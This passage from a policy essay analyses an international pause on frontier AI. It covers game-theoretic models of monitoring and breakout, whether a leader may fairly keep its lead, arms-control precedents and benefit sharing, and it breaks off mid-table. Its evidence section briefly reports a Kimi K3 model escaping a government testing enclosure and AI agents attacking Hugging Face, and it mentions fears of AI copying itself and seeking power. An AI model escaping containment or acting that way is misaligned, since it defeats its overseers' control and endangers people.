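Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to stay in the agreement. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

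| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that learns in time that the other has broken the pause restarts its own programme, and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is what a country gets by keeping to the pause.

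A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32% chance of discovery. If monitors make *m* findings a month on average and the window is *w* months, the chance is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and pays 27 × *m* for monitoring, so it will accept at most 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the trailing state's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

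| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement does not fail in month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause is so close to its end that a breakout could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. Matched safety research instead makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. A safer agreement is worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more to prevent cheating.

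Deterrence at this level offers little protection, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, even at the start.

Better monitoring can also make it harder to get both sides to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good, but neither is sure that the other ever will. With faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early halt that was otherwise possible, although even faster detection makes it possible again. This is more a reason for both governments to stop on the same day than a reason to do without inspectors.

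### What survives if the numbers change

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control, and the result is sensitive to them, so the dates are not forecasts. The game also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while Gan's simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let the other country pull ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, cooperation would last only until month 0.1.

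Gan's model includes only two countries, but a third could catch up while both paused. In the model, inspectors never raise false alarms, and monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, however, argue that arms control is rare precisely because the openness it requires can endanger the country being inspected. Including false alarms or that security risk would probably make agreement harder. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make agreement easier by giving both countries more future cooperation to lose.

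Regardless of the payoffs, if both countries' models stay frozen and the trailing state's research capacity keeps growing, its catch-up time keeps falling towards zero. Slower growth only delays this. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Plan A has compute doubling every one to three years from 2034, so warning time would shrink much more slowly than in Gan's example. Whatever the particular values, halving the warning time doubles the monitoring needed to deter a breakout.

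The decline would stop if the agreement froze chips as well as models. The same article favours starting that way, with a ban on building more compute and slow progress through better software. It concedes that progress through more compute is probably safer, because developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read. Freezing each country's chips at their present level would also give a trailing state another complaint, because chips are the source of the leader's lasting advantage. The freeze would therefore make the pause less fair as well as more stable.

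### Why letting the trailing state catch up is risky

The obvious way to make the pause fairer is a catch-up allowance that lets the trailing state build more chips. In Gan's main example, the trailing state's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The table shows what happens if the trailing state has much more compute but remains six months behind and relies entirely on its own research. The one-fifth case applies Gan's formula to roughly the ratio of Chinese to American compute in Epoch AI's count of large clusters.

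| Trailing state's compute | Months to catch up at the start | Monitoring needed, compared with the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, mostly diffusion | 12.0 | 1 |
| One fifth of the leader's | 8.7 | 1.4 times |
| Half of the leader's | 6.0 | 2 times |
| Equal to the leader's | 4.4 | 2.7 times |

Any remaining diffusion would make these catch-up times even shorter. At Gan's original monitoring cost, a trailing state with at least half the leader's compute could not get an agreement, because the warning time starts below 6.89 months. Halving that cost would let two countries with equal compute begin a pause, but by the same formula the pause would last only about five months. A catch-up allowance can therefore answer the entrenchment objection but, for the same reason, make the leader less willing to sign. Plan A has this problem because it would shrink the United States' compute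 lead over China from ten times to less than twice by 2040.

If the trailing state is allowed to train models up to the leader's level, a secret advance by either state will put it ahead as soon as the two are equal. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement works at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

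An allowance could offset some of this because it would probably give the trailing state a better chance in any race that followed a collapse, and so more to lose if its own cheating set one off. When Gan raises the trailing state's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the last month of cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 25.7. But that calculation leaves the trailing state's compute unchanged. The agreement would still need 5.39 months of warning, and it would get only 4.4 if the trailing state had equal compute.

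Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a rival's catching up can even be part of stable restraint. They model two competing firms, but think the model may also apply to the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough and safety research is not too far behind, the leader does best to slow down or stop while its rival catches up. Both then advance only as fast as safety research does.

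This result differs from Gan's mainly because each firm can see the other's progress immediately, and a lead brings extra profit instead of lasting control. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain at moderate levels of risk. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a three-month lead. At high enough risk, restraint is possible however long firms can hide their progress. The conflict between fairness and stability is therefore sharpest when governments are slow to detect cheating and think a disaster fairly unlikely. That is a good reason to have inspections working before a catch-up allowance takes effect.

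Negotiators could also narrow the gap by requiring the leader to give up its most capable models. *AI breakout time*, an essay published in September 2026, proposes limiting models according to how long a skilled team would need to develop dangerous models from permitted ones, and suggests a minimum of two to three years. If the best existing models would allow a team to do this too quickly, their owners would have to destroy them. Tighter limits on chips could preserve the same breakout time while leaving better models in use. Destroying the leader's best models would reduce its advantage without giving the trailing state more compute, but downloadable models already in circulation limit how far capabilities can be lowered. The leader would also have to give up systems its companies already sell.

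## Whether a shared danger justifies preserving a lead

If letting the trailing state catch up makes a pause harder to sustain, the leader can present the choice as one between a freeze that leaves others behind and a race that might kill everybody. The argument has five steps:

1. Unrestricted development endangers everyone.
2. A freeze lowers the danger.
3. No feasible freeze removes the lead.
4. Each trailing state gains more in safety than it loses in position.
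5. So each trailing state has good reason to comply.

A defender of this argument can grant that the lead is a matter of luck and that the freeze would make it last. They disagree with the entrenchment objection about whether the trailing states would refuse such a freeze if they were free to.

### Who believes in the danger

One objection to the first step is that the people giving the warning would profit from the remedy. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance" and pointed out that their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thought it fair to ask whether the warnings served competitive interests, but found that suspicion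 harder to sustain after AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

Such suspicions are a good reason to look for people who share the worry but have nothing to gain from an American lead, and China has many of them. In 2024 Chinese standards bodies working under the country's internet and AI regulator published a safety framework that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website later mentioned threats to human survival. Chinese models can also pose risks. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the enclosure in which a British government institute was testing it.

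Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. They think its drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, partly because they released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. That makes the framework better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic speech. But Sheehan and Singer also judged that Beijing still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a third version of the framework in September 2026.

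China's leader has raised both the danger and the complaint about fairness. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for measures to "forestall loss of control", opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" and warned against a "new historical injustice in AI". Global Times also accepts that the risks are shared. Four days before it published its investigation, it ran Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which reported that Chinese experts thought no winner of the race could escape the risks.

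Scientists from China and the West have signed several joint statements:

- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that top Chinese scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety. At the same conference Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control.
- **London, 2026.** Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among those who called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse a common threat to states. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They named loss of control as a further challenge.
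- **Red lines.** Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes an appeal for enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Many of its signatories, including senior Chinese scientists, had earlier called for bans on AI that copies itself or seeks power.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more statements of this kind. In one, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI picked statements that support its campaign, so the collection cannot show how common these views are.

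There is much less evidence of agreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because the think tank thought it unlikely to happen soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. That figure is weak evidence of how likely researchers think a disaster is, since they can think one quite possible and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

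The danger is also only partly shared. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed concern that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A freeze that left the most capable models in American hands would do little to reduce that threat. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". Liu also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

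In the first step, the claim that the danger exists therefore has wide support, but the claim that it is large has much less. The rest of the argument depends on how large the danger is.

### Whether a freeze would help, and whether the lead must stay

A freeze lowers the danger only while the parties keep to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that a pause asks each side to give up an advantage on faith that its rival is doing the same, and doubts that Beijing would do so while American companies were ahead. Inspections can reduce the reliance on faith, but any estimate of a freeze's safety benefit still has to include the chance that it collapses.

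The third step is true only of removing the lead completely. A leader cannot hand back what it knows, as the designers of the Baruch Plan recognised. But it can shrink its lead by giving up its best systems (levelling down) or by sharing methods, access or income. Levelling down has a small precedent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic noted that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems, so switching off one company's models may remove less danger than it seems.

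A better argument against full equality is that two equal rivals may get less warning of each other's cheating. That is a reason to close only part of the gap, or to compensate the trailing state for the rest, but not to leave the whole gap as it is. When officials in the leading state call sharing infeasible, they may only mean that they would refuse to share. A rescuer who demands $100,000 to pull someone out of the water can truthfully say that no cheaper rescue is available, but only because the rescuer refuses to accept less.

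### An invented example

The fourth step compares two quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a surviving world is worth 100, and a leader and a trailing state divide it between them. Racing carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the world survives the race, the trailing state expects a 45% share, since it has some chance of catching up. A freeze cuts the risk to 5% but locks the trailing state's share at 40%.

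| | Chance of survival | Trailing state's share | Value to trailing state | Value to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 45% | 36 | 44 |
| Freeze that locks in the lead | 95% | 40% | 38 | 57 |
| Freeze that keeps the race's expected shares | 95% | 45% | 42.75 | 52.25 |
| Freeze with the gain split equally | 95% | 45.8% | 43.5 | 51.5 |

The trailing state should prefer the locked-in freeze, which gives it 38, to a race, which gives it 36. But the freeze creates a total gain of 15, and the leader takes 13 of it. With an equal split, the trailing state would have 43.5, and the leader would still be 7.5 better off than in a race. The trailing state may therefore consent to a freeze because both states gain from it, but that mutual gain doesn't make the terms fair.

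That consent is also fragile. If the trailing state puts the risk of racing at 10%, a race is worth 40.5 to it, and it should refuse the freeze. It breaks even at a risk of about 15.6%, where a race is worth 38 (84.4% of 45). The freeze also has to be fairly reliable. If it had a one-in-three chance of collapsing into a race as dangerous as the original, its average risk would be 10%, and at a 40% share it would be worth 36, no more than racing.

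The leader would prefer these terms to a race whether or not it believed in the danger, because it gets 57 from the freeze and would get only 55 from even a perfectly safe race. The trailing state therefore cannot infer anything about the risk from the leader's support. If the gain were split equally, the leader would expect to benefit from the freeze only if it put the risk of racing above about 6.4%. Offering those terms would be evidence that it was worried, which would partly answer the suspicion about its motives.

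The two governments have to agree on the risk before they can agree on terms, because the risk determines how much there is to divide. If racing carries a 20% risk, the freeze creates a gain of 15. At 10% the gain is 5, and at 5% there is none. Their estimates don't have to be identical, though, and they can differ more if the terms are better. If the freeze kept the trailing state's share at 45%, that state would expect to gain whenever it thought racing was more dangerous than freezing.

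Wagman thinks Washington and Beijing don't need broad agreement as long as they have "agreement on catastrophe". They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, and slow specified kinds of work if those signs appeared. This is a promising way around a dispute about probability, since a government that thinks the risk is low can sign expecting never to have to slow down. The two governments would still have to agree on which signs were serious enough.

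Countries with no frontier AI companies can accept the fourth step most easily, provided they keep their access to AI. UN News (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General's priorities include international safety standards and building up developing countries' own AI capacity. A freeze that provided only the standards would serve developing countries less well than one that provided both.

### What a leader may charge for safety

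The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one party can exploit another even when both gain from the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains his view with a hiker, lost in a desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is much better off than without the water, but worse off than if the price had been fair. Similarly, a trailing state that receives 38 is 2 better off than in a race, but 5.5 worse off than with an equal split.

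Bargaining theory gives some support to the equal split. The mathematician John Nash argued that rational parties would choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains over having no agreement. That product is 26 (2 × 13) for the locked-in freeze and 56.25 (7.5 × 7.5) for the equal split, the highest possible in this example. Brian Barry argued more practically that neither party would accept an arbitrator it expected to award it less than it could get by bargaining directly, so an acceptable arbitrator has to come close to Nash's answer.

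The desert case shows why the split of the gain is still an unreliable test of fairness. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, about 99.9% of the gain from the sale goes to the hiker, yet nobody would say the hiker is exploiting the seller. The AI example can mislead in the same way. Suppose each government also values its people's survival at 100, separately from its share of the world. The trailing state then gains 17 from the locked-in freeze and the leader gains 28, so the trailing state's part of the total gain rises from 13% to 38%, although the terms are the same. A leader could defend almost any terms for safety by pointing out how much survival is worth to the trailing state.

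Wertheimer's own standard was the price that a competitive market would set if neither party could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. No such market exists for restraint in AI development, so negotiators cannot look up the price. A simpler rule seems to fit better, under which a leader that asks for a freeze on safety grounds should not improve its relative position through it. In the example, the trailing state would keep its 45% share and gain 6.75, while the leader would gain 8.25. These shares do not depend on how highly each side values survival.

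It also spreads the burden more fairly. In the desert case only the hiker is in danger, but here the leader needs the trailing state's restraint as much as the trailing state needs the leader's. Yet the locked-in freeze shifts five points of expected share from the trailing state to the leader. Under Henry Shue's principles for sharing the costs of climate change, the burden would instead fall mostly on those who caused the problem and those with the most resources. The first principle applies only in part, because Chinese companies are racing too. The second clearly applies to the United States, and also to China when it is compared with poorer countries.

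Generous terms create a moral hazard, because if leaders pay states to give up a race, other states have a reason to enter one. The ozone fund faced the same problem and dealt with it by setting a cut-off date.

### A lead that chip controls helped to create

Keeping the shares that each side expects from a race is fair only if the race itself is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who needs money at once because burglars have emptied her hotel room. She has only her phone to sell and only one buyer. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but now she would take as little as $100, and the buyer would pay up to $200. Nash's method gives a price of $150 because it takes her desperation as given, whatever the cause.

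The American chip controls raise the same difficulty. Suppose, in the invented example, that without them the trailing state would expect to get half of the world if it survived. Racing would then be worth 40 to it, so a freeze worth 38 would leave it worse off. The existing controls are still part of the no-agreement baseline, but that does not show that the gap they helped create is a fair starting point.

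Philosophers disagree about how much the origin of a weakness matters. Hillel Steiner holds that one party exploits another only when an earlier injustice has given it better terms. On his view, China would have to show that the controls were unjust. That is difficult because states have no general duty to sell advanced chips to a rival, and the United States has real security reasons for refusing. Robert Goodin thinks it is wrong to press an advantage over the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. Matt Zwolinski points out that people can profit from an injustice without exploiting anyone. For example, a builder may charge the normal price to replace a house that an arsonist burned down.

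The United States is not in the builder's position, because it imposed the controls itself. It is also hard to say how much of its lead they explain. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that within a year of one tightening of the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of chips Washington had tried to block. The objection is much stronger against new controls, such as those Amodei proposed alongside the slowdown. China could reasonably refuse to start a freeze when the United States had just widened the gap.

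### Whether a trailing state should accept anyway

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, which a leader might use to argue that offering an unfair freeze cannot be worse than offering nothing, because even an unfair freeze does some good. Even the claim's defenders apply it only where the stronger party has a right not to deal at all. A water seller may have a right to stay at home, but a leader that refuses a freeze goes on racing, which in the example exposes everybody to a 20% risk of catastrophe, including billions of people whom nobody has asked. The leader has no clear right to do this, so it cannot treat its restraint as a favour that entitles it to something in return.

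The trailing state has no right to impose that risk either. Allen Wood warns that preventing an exploitative deal can leave the weaker party worse off than the deal would have. A trailing state that puts the risk of racing at 20% and cannot get a better offer should therefore sign for 38, both for its own sake and for that of other countries.

The trailing side has good reason to ask for more first, because the leader would still gain a great deal at 43.5. But asking is dangerous, since both sides keep racing while they argue and each may wait for the other to concede. The leader can reduce that danger more easily, because it can improve the offer by several units and still be far better off than in a race.

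So the fifth step holds for a trailing state that believes the risk is high and cannot get better terms. But if it thought the terms unfair, the safety gain would be its only reason to comply. It would lose that reason if its scientists lowered their estimate of the risk from 20% to 15%, because racing would then be worth 38.25 to it.

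## What the cases have in common, and terms for an AI freeze

A trailing state that stays in a freeze only for its own safety may leave once it believes the danger has lessened. Past agreements offered trailing states other reasons to stay, with mixed results.

| Agreement | Leader | Kind of limit | Offered to the trailing side | Delivered? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | United States and Britain | Fixed ratio | No new bases near Japan | Yes | Japan gave notice; ended in 1936 |
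| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Zero for all, in stages | Atomic plants and knowledge, then American disarmament | Never began | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear-weapon states | Ban for the others, no cap on the five | Civil technology, disarmament talks | Technology partly, disarmament mostly not | In force, permanent since 1995 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | Standstill on launchers | Freedom to add warheads and bombers | Yes | Term ended in 1977 |
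| Iran deal, 2015 | United States and five other powers | Temporary caps on Iran | Sanctions relief, end dates | Until 2018 | The United States withdrew |
| Ozone treaty, 1990 terms | Rich countries | Zero for all, later for poorer countries | Ten extra years, costs of conversion | Mostly | In force, CFCs phased out |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Rich countries | Cuts for rich countries only | No limits | Yes | The United States never ratified it; Paris replaced it |

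The next table applies the five questions about legitimacy to the same agreements. The verdicts are rough and are made from the trailing side's position. For SALT I, that side is the United States, which had fewer launchers.

| Agreement | Free consent | Better than no agreement | Concession by the leader | End or review | Enforceable promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
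| Baruch Plan | Yes | Doubtful | Only at the end | No date | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly | Yes, for most | Little | Once, in 1995 | No |
| SALT I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Iran deal | Partly | Yes, until 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ozone treaty | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the United States | Yes | No |

### Patterns and exceptions

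Leading states kept promises of specific compensation more often than promises of future restraint. The ban on Pacific bases took effect together with the limits on battleships, and donors paid most of what they pledged to the ozone fund. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament but set no date or quantity, and they are not negotiating now. The main exception is Iran, whose sanctions relief was specific but lasted less than three years.

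Cost may explain this better than precision does. Neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for large bases in the places where the 1922 treaty banned them, and the ozone fund cost its donors little. Perhaps leaders are precise mainly about promises that are cheap to keep. A trailing state should therefore trust cheap promises more than expensive ones, and should ask for the expensive ones to be fulfilled in advance.

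Giving states unequal formal ranks did harm that material losses can't explain. France gave up almost nothing in 1922, yet anger about its ranking helped bring down a government. Henry Jackson objected to lower American launcher numbers even though the United States led in warheads. But the ozone treaty also put countries into two classes. India had called the original version discriminatory, but it joined once the lower class received money and the same final limit as everyone else. States seem to resent a lower rank with no way out of it. Even that resentment did not end an agreement by itself, since Japan lived with its ratio for twelve years before giving notice.

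Some trailing states kept leverage after signing. Japan could give notice of withdrawal, and developing countries held half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. The non-nuclear states could decide in 1995 how long to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they extended it indefinitely and so gave up later decisions on extension. Iran still had its engineers and centrifuges, so it could respond to the American withdrawal by enriching more uranium, though this did not restore the sanctions relief. In an AI freeze, a close rival's best leverage would be its ability to catch up, which is also what the leader fears most.

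Fair terms do not always last longer. The naval treaty does well on nearly all five questions but lasted less than fifteen years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does badly on the last three, yet it has been in force for 56 years because non-nuclear states benefit from their neighbours' restraint.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of these patterns firmly. They were also chosen because somebody disputed the lead or tried to design terms around such a dispute, so agreements that nobody called unfair are missing. Conditions for an AI agreement also differ from those in the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux doubts that a multilateral AI agreement will have a similar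 basis until the major powers agree on what stability in AI means.

### A common ceiling and room to catch up

China could plausibly take the lead in AI, whereas most countries have no frontier AI company. The same term can therefore be worth a lot to China and almost nothing to those countries.

| Term | Worth to China | Worth to a state without frontier AI | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
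| Common ceiling in place of a standstill | High | Low | Zero CFCs for all |
| Catch-up allowance | High | Low without money | Ten extra years for CFCs |
| Restraint by the leader first | Moderate | Moderate | Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests |
| Relief from chip controls | High | Depends on wealth | Sanctions relief for Iran |
| Guaranteed access to models and compute | Low | High | Research reactors |
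| Shared revenue | Low | High | Ozone fund |
| Shared safety research | Moderate | Moderate | None close |
| Vote on lifting the limit | High | High | Ozone fund's committee |
| Fixed term, renewed by both classes | High | Moderate | The 1995 decision, as a warning |

A common ceiling would let China train models as good as the best American ones, whereas a standstill would forbid this. Daniel Kokotajlo presents this catching up as one of Plan A's aims in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier so that a few companies or a president do not control all the most capable AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts that if companies had to publish their research, newcomers with money could buy compute and use it to train frontier models, and the industry would come to resemble car manufacturing.

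Most governments don't have that money. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points to high public debt and recommends helping businesses adopt AI instead of pursuing costly industrial policies. Permission to train a frontier model is worth little to such countries, much as the right to 175,000 tons of battleships was worth little to France.

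Negotiators would also have to choose whether the ceiling limits the percentage of compute each country uses for research or the absolute amount. One policy that Kokotajlo's team suggests would reserve 80% of compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, equal percentages give them 20 and 4 units for research, which preserves the five-to-one ratio. A common ceiling of 10 units would instead let the United States use a tenth of its compute for research and China use half. Their research capacity would then be equal without any transfer of chips to China.

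The drawback is that the United States could move its other 90 units into research as soon as the agreement collapsed, while China could add only 10. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from serving customers. But this ceiling seems a better compromise than a transfer of chips, because it would make the lead less useful during the agreement and still leave the United States able to respond to cheating.

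A catch-up allowance for models is riskier, because a secret advance matters more between equals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also cites models of competition in which sharing technology encourages the lagging state to race by improving its chance of winning. The ten extra years for CFCs are weak evidence against this worry, since Chinese refrigerators posed no security threat to other states. An allowance should therefore begin only after inspections have worked for some time.

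### Restraint by the leader first, and chips

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because much of China's progress builds on American companies' progress.

The earlier example of diffusion, in which the United States starts six months ahead, shows roughly how much of its lead a slowdown would lose. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese research did not depend on them, the lead would disappear. With diffusion, about three months of it would remain after a year at half speed, and about 4.8 months would remain after three months.

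A leader that goes first counters the suspicion that it only wants to hold others back, provided it gives something up by doing so. Brezhnev's moratorium on missiles in Europe persuaded few people because the Soviet Union was already ahead there. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was a more genuine concession, though the United States did not match it. American AI companies have so far paused training only briefly. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models after disclosing incidents in July 2026, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

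China would value relief from chip controls more than almost anything else. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* describes a 2025 deal in which Washington licensed the two companies to export particular chips to China in return for 15% of their sales there. So the controls are negotiable, though the United States has since tightened them again.

Extra chips would give the leader less warning of a breakout and make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, which Anthropic urges the United States not to do. The two sides would also disagree about the form of relief, since the United States would prefer licences it could revoke, while Iran's experience gives China good reason to want chips on its own soil. A promise to add no further controls while China complies would be easier to agree on, because it would give China nothing it could use in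 a breakout and China could see at once if Washington broke it.

Outside China, relief mainly helps countries that can afford large data centres. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that American partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could become prototypes for similar arrangements if Washington carries them out well. Poorer countries would need someone to pay for chips and electricity.

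### Proposals to share the benefits

For these countries, compensation means benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

The money could come from several sources. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, but only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

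Shares seem the most reliable of these, because the fund would own them before the profits arrived. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to give anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes a larger bargain, in which the United States and China agree beforehand that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options have the same average value, so this assumes that governments dislike risk, which seems likely when the alternative is defeat. But the paper concedes that the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards, which makes the promise more like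 nuclear disarmament under Article VI than the ozone fund.

Other proposals are smaller and more practical:

- **A UN fund.** In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).
- **Development banks.** *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, along with controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data.
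- **Sharing with safeguards.** Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.
- **Training places.** China promised 5,000 places for developing countries over five years when 29 countries founded its World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, according to Asia Times.
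- **Incentives to join a treaty.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for an international laboratory and for sharing AI resources with members. In one scheme, members would also restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet its standards, much like the trade ban in the ozone treaty.

Three billion dollars would buy little access to AI. Dennis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that moderate use of an advanced model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At that price, the whole fund would pay for one year's use by about 14 million people. Prices for a given level of capability have been falling quickly, but a fund that spent its money on subscriptions would also shrink quickly.

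Access alone also doesn't ensure that people benefit. In its November 2026 *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some, users can bypass safety protections more easily. Testing with native speakers would serve both development and safety. The panel also reports documented benefits from specialised tools in health and agriculture, which countries can use without frontier models.

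One could object to treating any of this as compensation for accepting a freeze. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Its example is a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and children died in births that the forceps might have made safe. If the claim is sound, a leader that offers poor countries access in return for their consent is partly offering them something it already owes them.

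Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met, so it does not support every demand for sharing. A leader could still offer more than basic needs require as compensation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate the claim to benefit from the technology from a right to a say in how it is governed, so paying for access would not settle a dispute about votes.

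Benefit sharing can strengthen a lead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes rewards for joining a coalition on safe AI from rewards meant to secure the American lead. The second kind might satisfy the recipients but would confirm China's fear of containment.

### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that sharing AI could do more harm than good. Surveillance agencies could use it against citizens, and terrorists could get help with biological weapons. More developers at the frontier could also increase pressure to cut safety testing. Poorer countries might suffer most from a resulting disaster because they have fewer resources to respond.

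How serious this is depends on what the leader shares.

| What the leader shares | Can it take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
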